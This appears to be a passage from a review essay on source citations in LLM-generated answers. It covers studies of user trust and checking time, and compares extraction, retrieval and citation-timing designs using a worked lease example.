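PaperTrail draws attention to gaps. An ordinary citation shows only that a source exists, but seems to raise trust slightly. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the cited web pages were ones that a Google search had found for the answer. For others, they were random pages from earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared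 as numbers, and hovering over one showed the web address.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, the researchers estimated that relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones 0.13.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but an increase of 0.13 points is weak evidence for that. Their analysis also treats 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The 0.26-point gap between relevant and random citations is puzzling, because people who didn't hover saw the same citation numbers in both conditions, and people hovered on only about one answer in ten. To produce that gap, those few answers would have had to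 score about 2.6 points lower. Yet answers whose random citations people checked averaged 7.55, not far below the average for answers without citations. Much of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the groups.

Doctors also prefer answers with good links. *Enhancing clinicians’ trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl, Hetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized study in which 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a RAG chatbot that shows references and previews of the source text, on ten cancer cases.

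| | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiable sources | 84% | 35% |

The urologists consistently preferred UroBot for accuracy, verifiability and trust. UroBot's references led to the right subsection and page of the guideline, whereas 28% of ChatGPT's citations were outdated or didn't exist, and 83% didn't name a specific section.

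This is good evidence that retrieval made the chatbot better, but not that the links caused the trust. UroBot also gave more correct advice, and a urologist may recognize good advice without opening a source. Testing the effect of the links would require comparing UroBot with a version that gives the same answers without them. About a quarter of UroBot's recommendations were incorrect, and the important question for patients is whether the previews helped urologists notice these errors.

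Splitting an answer into claims doesn't always lower trust. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised trust in a randomized trial on cancer treatment. This may be because a display full of confirmed claims is reassuring, unlike PaperTrail's red cards.

### How often people check, and how long it takes

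In the experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, participants checked citations on 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). Checking meant only hovering over a citation to see its address, so participants must have read the cited pages even less often, if the site let them open the pages at all. More than half of the participants who saw citations never checked one. Those who did tended to trust the answer less, probably because doubt led them to check.

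These people had nothing at stake, and many presumably asked questions whose answers they already knew. A lawyer or doctor might check far more often. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) surveyed 200 people for *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* and found that users preferred search engines to chatbots without citations for high-stakes questions, partly because they could see where the information came from.

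The same researchers timed 31 trained annotators as they decided whether cited passages supported a sentence. Sentences built from direct quotations were the quickest to check. Paraphrases of the same quotations took over 40% longer, and sentences that GPT-4 had written without sources, with citations added afterwards, took about three times as long. The GPT-4 sentences had 3.1 citations on average, compared with 1.2 for the quotations, so the annotators had more to read. Google Gemini's sentences had only one citation each but still took longer than the paraphrases, so the number of citations doesn't fully explain the differences.

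Pointing readers to the right part of a document also saves time, though less than one might expect. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), annotators comparing summary sentences with whole documents took 225 seconds on average without help and 178 seconds when a model had highlighted the relevant spans, a saving of 21%. The saving is probably much larger for long documents such as the police files. None of these experiments timed people checking the same claims against a span, a page and a whole document, so we don't know how much time each more precise citation saves.

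### Faster checks that miss more errors

Precise links make checking faster, but some of the time saved may be time that readers would have spent finding mistakes. The best evidence for this comes from *HoT* (2025), which tested a method where the model marks key facts in a question and the matching parts of its answer, and the reader sees both highlighted. Each of 63 students saw ten answers to math problems and reading questions, drawn from a pool in which half the answers were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

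| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights were faster and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Accuracy varied a lot between students, so the 17-point drop is an imprecise estimate.

The researchers argue that highlights still help overall because models are usually right. By their figures, this holds if more than about 75% of answers are correct. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are correct. With highlights, readers would wrongly reject 140 correct answers instead of 191, but they would accept 45 wrong answers instead of 28. In this example, highlights do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, as it is with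 drug doses but not with trivia.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources that people could verify made them rely less on incorrect ones.

Easier checking could also lead people to check more often, but the students couldn't show this because they had to judge every answer. The share of errors a reader catches is the share of claims they check multiplied by the share of errors they notice when checking. Someone who checks 10% of claims and notices 72% of the errors in them catches about 7% of all errors. If highlights cut the share they notice to 55%, they would have to check 13% of claims to catch as many. This seems achievable, but they would still miss more than 90% of errors.

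What the interface highlights may matter as much as how precisely it highlights. Highlighting the words that match draws attention to the supported part of a claim, while most of the failures in the clinical guideline study were details that the quotation didn't cover. Marking unsupported details, as PaperTrail tries to do, seems more useful. But Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the edited texts, so we don't know whether their participants corrected more errors.

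## Extraction with source links compared with retrieval that cites sources

Interfaces such as PaperTrail can only display links that a system has already made. The usefulness of those links depends partly on whether the system chose the passage before, while or after writing the claim. Buchmann and Gurevych classify question-answering systems by this timing, and fact extraction adds a fourth category.

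### Four orders of operation

- The system extracts a fact and then locates it, as LangExtract does.
- The system selects evidence and then writes. The model marks useful passages, then composes each sentence from the ones it marked.
- The system writes and cites together. The model adds citations as it goes, as in ordinary RAG and Claude's citations feature.
- The system writes and then searches for citations. Once the answer is complete, a separate step looks for passages that match it. BLIP belongs here too, although it looks for a passage that reproduces the answer.

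The order also affects whether a link can show that the model relied on a passage, because a passage can have influenced the claim only if the model read it before writing.

Extraction and RAG also overlap. VerbatimRAG retrieves passages like any RAG system but returns only quotations. *Select-And-Extract* (Tang and Han, 2026) adds an extraction step to RAG. The system usually retrieves 20 candidate texts, and a model uses short descriptions to pick five and copies the relevant facts into a table. For a simple factual question, each row holds a fact, a quotation, a source and a date. The model then answers from the table alone. Both steps improved results with a nine-billion-parameter model, but selection helped more: the average score on three question sets fell from 57.5 to 53.0 without extraction and to 44.4 without selection.

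If a model drops a "not" when it fills in a table row, it can't recover the word when it later answers from the table. EffiRAG, a system described in *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (2026), avoids this by using extracted facts mainly to find text. Each fact links to its original chunk, which remains the evidence for the answer, because a short extracted relation may omit a date, a negation or a condition.

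### One lease, two designs

Suppose an office lease contains these sentences, several pages apart:

1. The landlord may raise the rent by giving 90 days' written notice.
2. The tenant may end this lease by giving 90 days' written notice.
3. No notice to end the lease may take effect before 1 March 2027.
4. A tenant who leaves early must pay a fee of two months' rent.

If someone asks what the tenant has to do to end the lease early, a complete answer includes the notice, the earliest date and the fee.

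With linked extraction, a developer defines a field for each of these in advance, and the model reads the whole lease to fill them in. The model could still miss sentence 4 and leave the fee field empty. An empty field might prompt someone to check the lease, or lead them to conclude that there is no fee. If the developer never thought of a fee, the output won't have a field for it.

The link or the label can also be wrong. "90 days' written notice" occurs in sentences 1 and 2, so software could link the tenant's notice period to the sentence about rent. The number and quotation would be correct, but a reader who followed the link would find the wrong rule. The model could also extract "1 March 2027" correctly but mislabel it as the lease's expiry date. The link would lead to the right sentence, but the database would list the office as vacant from March.

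With cited RAG, nobody has to define the fields, but the search has to find all three relevant sentences. If it misses sentence 4, the answer might be, "The tenant must give 90 days' written notice, effective no earlier than 1 March 2027 [2][3]." The cited sentences support every word, and nothing in the answer indicates that it omits a fee.

The model might also write that the tenant must send the notice "by certified mail [2]". This lease doesn't require that, but many do, so the model could easily add it from memory. Finally, it might state the fee correctly but cite sentence 3, which contains only a date.

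A checker that compares claims with cited passages should catch the certified mail and the misplaced citation, but it can't catch the missing fee in either design. It would catch the mislabeled date only if the developer turned the label into a full claim, such as "The lease expires on 1 March 2027", and checked that claim against the whole sentence.

### Selecting the evidence first

In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) tried to make citations both short and reliable by choosing them before writing. A model first copies relevant spans from the source documents, and software locates them by string matching and drops any it can't find. The model then groups the spans, one group for each planned sentence, and writes each sentence with its group as the citation. In the version that people evaluated, the model grouped the spans and wrote the sentences in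 a single step.

For the lease, it would ideally select sentences 2, 3 and 4, group them and write one sentence about leaving early. If it didn't select sentence 4, the fee would again be missing.

The researchers compared this method with an ALCE prompt that had the same model, an early Gemini, cite whole documents as it wrote:

| | Whole documents, cited while writing | Spans, selected first |
|---|---|---|
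| Answers: sentences with full support | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Answers: time to check | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Answers: helpfulness (out of 5) | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Summaries: sentences with full support | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Summaries: time to check | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |

For answers, the spans supported more of the sentences than whole documents did, even though they averaged 48 tokens per sentence, about 1/45 of the documents' length. Whole documents have a big advantage in this test because they also contain all the text around the spans.

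Summaries did worse, probably because the model still saw the surrounding text when it wrote. The software marks the selected spans but leaves the rest of each document in place, so the model can use details from the text around a span. Slobodkin and colleagues found that the spans partly supported about 42% of the 109 sentences that had failed, and that the missing details were often in the same sentence of the source or the next one. They consider this a minor problem because a reader can look nearby. But more than half of the failed sentences did not have even partial support from their spans. The method also needs several model calls, and a mistake in selecting spans can affect the final text.

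Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, also choose the evidence first, but they train a model to do it. The model lists the points that the documents can support, links each point to its documents, and declines to answer if there are no such points. Another model turns the list into prose with citations. They argue that writing and citing together forces a model to make too many choices at once. With $n$ documents and $m$ claims, and at least one citation per claim, the number of possible assignments is

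$$(2^n - 1)^m.$$

Five documents and four claims give $31^4$, or 923,521, possible combinations of citations. Choosing among them is less daunting than it looks, since most are absurd and a model never has to consider them. The list only moves the choice to an earlier step, where the model can still get it wrong.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, CAGE achieved a citation F1 of 80.7 on ASQA, compared with 66.8 for the best competing method. Prompting the same small model to cite as it wrote gave 6.7, and adding citations afterwards gave 15.4, but those two methods had no special training, so these comparisons are less informative.

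### Citing during writing or afterwards

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an older study, found a trade-off between citation quality and answer quality when the model GLM-4 answered questions about long documents. When GLM-4 cited sentences as it wrote, its citation F1 was 65.4, but its answers scored only 95% as high as those it wrote without citations. Adding citations afterwards left the answers unchanged, but citation F1 was 57.3. The researchers also trained two small models on 44,600 cited answers. These models answered better than versions trained on the same answers with the citations removed, so the loss of answer quality wasn't inherent to citing.

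Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, made a broader comparison using Llama 3.1 8B. They tested several methods of each kind, including one pair that both retrieved text first and differed mainly in when they added citations. This pair gives the cleanest comparison:

| Dataset | F1, citing during | F1, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing during | Coverage, citing afterwards |
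|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| REASONS (scientific citations) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

F1 compares the system's citations with the reference citations. Citing during writing had a higher F1 on two datasets, and the two methods were nearly tied on the other two. Citing afterwards had higher coverage on all four, but it is unclear what this means. The paper defines coverage as the share of reference citations present in the response, which is almost the same as its definition of recall. Yet on ALCE, citing afterwards had a coverage of 0.62 and a recall of only 0.28.

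Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing for high-stakes uses. They also had two library staff members judge 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset. The cited sources supported every claim in 78% of outputs with citations added after writing, compared with 69% of those with citations added during writing. But these averages cover different mixes of methods, because the researchers couldn't run every method on every dataset.

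One result also contradicts their conclusion that retrieval consistently improves citations. On ALCE, adding citations afterwards had an F1 of 0.88 without retrieval and 0.34 with it. However, the prompt published for the condition without retrieval asks the model to answer and insert citations in a single response, so it hardly tests adding citations afterwards.

When citations are added seems to matter less than what text the model is given. Adding citations after the answer did badly in Gao and colleagues' test, where ChatGPT had answered without retrieved text. In the paired comparison here, both methods retrieved text before prompting the model. The differences were much smaller, and neither method was consistently better.

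### Citing sentences or paragraphs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* that models cite longer blocks more successfully, although shorter citations seem better for readers. They gave four models the same complete documents, divided into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and asked 585 questions. Each model wrote its answer and citations together, and an LLM judge scored the citations.

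| Model | Best block size (sentences) | Gain in citation F1 over single sentences | Answer correctness, single sentences | Answer correctness, best block size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 28% | 0.631 | 0.617 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32 | 59% | 0.564 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 26% | 0.719 | 0.724 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16 | 18% | 0.590 | 0.616 |

Larger blocks improved the citations while barely changing the answers. Longer blocks contain more evidence, so the researchers also compared only claims that cited similar amounts of text. Blocks of four to eight sentences, roughly a paragraph, did best in 12 of these 16 comparisons. The study didn't test citations to whole documents.

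The scoring probably exaggerates the benefit, because a block counts as relevant if any part of it is relevant. Suppose a model cites eight neighboring sentences, and two of them fully support the claim. The citations have a precision of 2/8 and an F1 of 0.40 if each sentence is cited separately, but both scores rise to 1 if the sentences are cited as one block, even though the reader gets the same text.

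Wang and colleagues reply that this rule doesn't affect recall, which fell at the largest block size in 14 of the 16 comparisons. This is good evidence that very large blocks are harmful, but it doesn't show that the gain from increasing block size from one sentence to eight is real. The comparisons that match the amount of cited text also involve different claims. For Llama 3.3 70B, one compares 339 claims that each cited about ten separate sentences with 1,077 claims that each cited a single block of eight. Claims that need ten scattered sentences may be harder to support.

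Their better point is about how single-sentence citations work in practice. Among claims that cited 8 to 15 separate sentences, the judge found only 30% to 39% of those sentences relevant. A reader would have to look up about nine sentences and discard most of them. The researchers didn't time anyone, but when they labeled 200 claims themselves, they often had to read beyond very short citations. With blocks of 16 or more sentences, they spent their effort finding the relevant part.

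Block size can also change which model looks best. Among claims citing 16 to 31 sentences, Llama 3.1 8B beat Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B with two-sentence blocks but lost to both with four-sentence blocks. A developer using a citation benchmark to choose a model should therefore check that the benchmark's citations are about as long as the ones the product will display.

### Quotations inside the answer

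Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, asked models to follow every claim with a document identifier and a verbatim quotation. They tried three methods: relying on the prompt alone, using software to block any word that would break the format or the exact quotation, and using software to replace a slightly wrong quotation with the closest passage in the document. The paper calls the third method "posthoc", although the model chooses the quotation as it writes and only the repair comes later. The researchers also tested a system that finishes the answer and then searches for matching sentences.

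The table shows F1 scores for citing the right documents and for quoting the right text. The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B, and the last uses answers from Gemma 3 12B.

| Method | ASQA: document | ASQA: quotation | BioASQ: document | BioASQ: quotation | ExpertQA: document | ExpertQA: quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 33.9 | 12.8 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 56.4 | 5.6 |
| Software enforces the format | 74.6 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 17.4 | 65.8 | 27.2 |
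| Software repairs the quotation | 81.0 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 24.2 | 53.9 | 28.4 |
| Answer first, then search | 93.7 | 75.1 | 47.4 | 16.8 | 82.5 | 32.7 |

In every row, the system was better at finding the right document than the right words. The ASQA scores are high partly because each question came with only 1.6 documents to choose from on average. Repair didn't help every model. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it lowered Gemma's quotation score from 28.8 to 20.9. The reference quotations for ASQA and ExpertQA came from a language model, with some manual correction, so a system could lose points for choosing a different but equally good sentence.

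Requiring quotations had mixed effects on the answers. On BioASQ, the published scores for four types of question average 33.3 without citations, 51.1 with the prompt alone, 53.1 with repair and 50.6 with enforcement. On ASQA, the corresponding scores were 12.5, 26.7, 15.3 and 12.5. Stricter rules lowered the ASQA scores because the system tried again after an invalid quotation and eventually declined to answer about 40% of the time. Declining may be right if the documents contain no explicit evidence, but it frustrates users whose questions need a small inference.

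The improvement over uncited answers is hard to interpret. On BioASQ's yes/no questions, the prompt alone raised the score from 38.6 to 81.8, but the models often answered yes or no without citing anything, so better grounding can't explain much of that increase.

The models also cited earlier documents more often, so an answer could quote without error and still ignore most of its sources. On BioASQ, where each question came with five documents, 81.8% of citations went to the first two.

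### The designs and the five promises

In the table below, "guaranteed" means that software enforces the promise, "measured" means that someone has tested it but nothing enforces it, and "not addressed" means that it has been neither tested nor enforced.

| Design | Pointer leads to real text | Quotation is verbatim | Passage supports the whole claim | Model relied on the passage | Source is true and fairly represented |
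|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract, then locate (LangExtract) | Guaranteed, if it finds a location | Guaranteed for exact matches | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Select, then write (Attribute First) | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Measured | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Select, then only quote (VerbatimRAG) | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Guaranteed for each quotation | Guaranteed | Not addressed |
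| Write and cite by number (ordinary RAG) | Measured | Not addressed | Measured | Measured | Measured in part |
| Write and cite, with software copying the passage (Claude) | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Measured in internal tests | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Write, then search for a citation | Guaranteed, if software picks the passage | Guaranteed, if software copies it | Measured | Not addressed | Not addressed |
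| Answer, then find a passage that reproduces it (BLIP) | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Measured in part | Not addressed | Not addressed |

VerbatimRAG guarantees the most because it adds no claims to the passages it quotes, though the quotations can still mislead. None of these designs guarantees that a passage supports a sentence or label generated by a model.

Attribute First partly addresses reliance by having the model write from the passages it selected, which makes it likely that the sentences depend on them. But Slobodkin and colleagues didn't change or remove those passages to see whether the sentences changed.

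### Which design suits which use

Linked extraction suits a company that wants the same facts from thousands of leases. It reads every page and gives each record the same fields, so the company can sort the records, find empty fields, and answer questions about the whole collection, such as how many tenants may leave before March 2027. Ordinary RAG can't count those tenants, because it passes only a few chunks to the model.

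The company should show the whole sentence around each extracted value, because reviewers can't tell from the value alone whether its label is wrong. It should also have people read a sample of complete leases to estimate how many facts the system missed.

RAG is better for open questions, such as why landlords have started charging these fees, because nobody could have defined the right fields in advance. It also needs less computation for occasional questions. Tang and Han tested SLIDERS, a system that extracts a database from the documents and then queries it, on 150 questions about financial filings. With the nine-billion-parameter model, SLIDERS answered 48% correctly and processed 111.5 million tokens, while ordinary RAG answered 57% correctly and processed 0.5 million. A stronger model would probably make better use of the database. A database built once could also serve many questions,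 but SLIDERS repeats the extraction for each one.

A system that only quotes is a better choice than either for a doctor who needs the exact wording of a guideline, provided it returns enough surrounding text. Selecting evidence first suits reports that people will check closely, since it produces ordinary prose with short citations. Adding citations afterwards makes most sense when the text already exists, such as a lawyer's draft. The search should then be allowed to return no source, because a sentence without a citation is more useful to the lawyer than one with a citation that only shares its topic.

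A company can also combine the designs by using the extracted fields to find the relevant leases and then having a model answer from their original text. For the question about leaving early, the fields would narrow thousands of leases to those with an early end date. The model would then read those leases in full, so it might find the fee even if the extraction had missed it.
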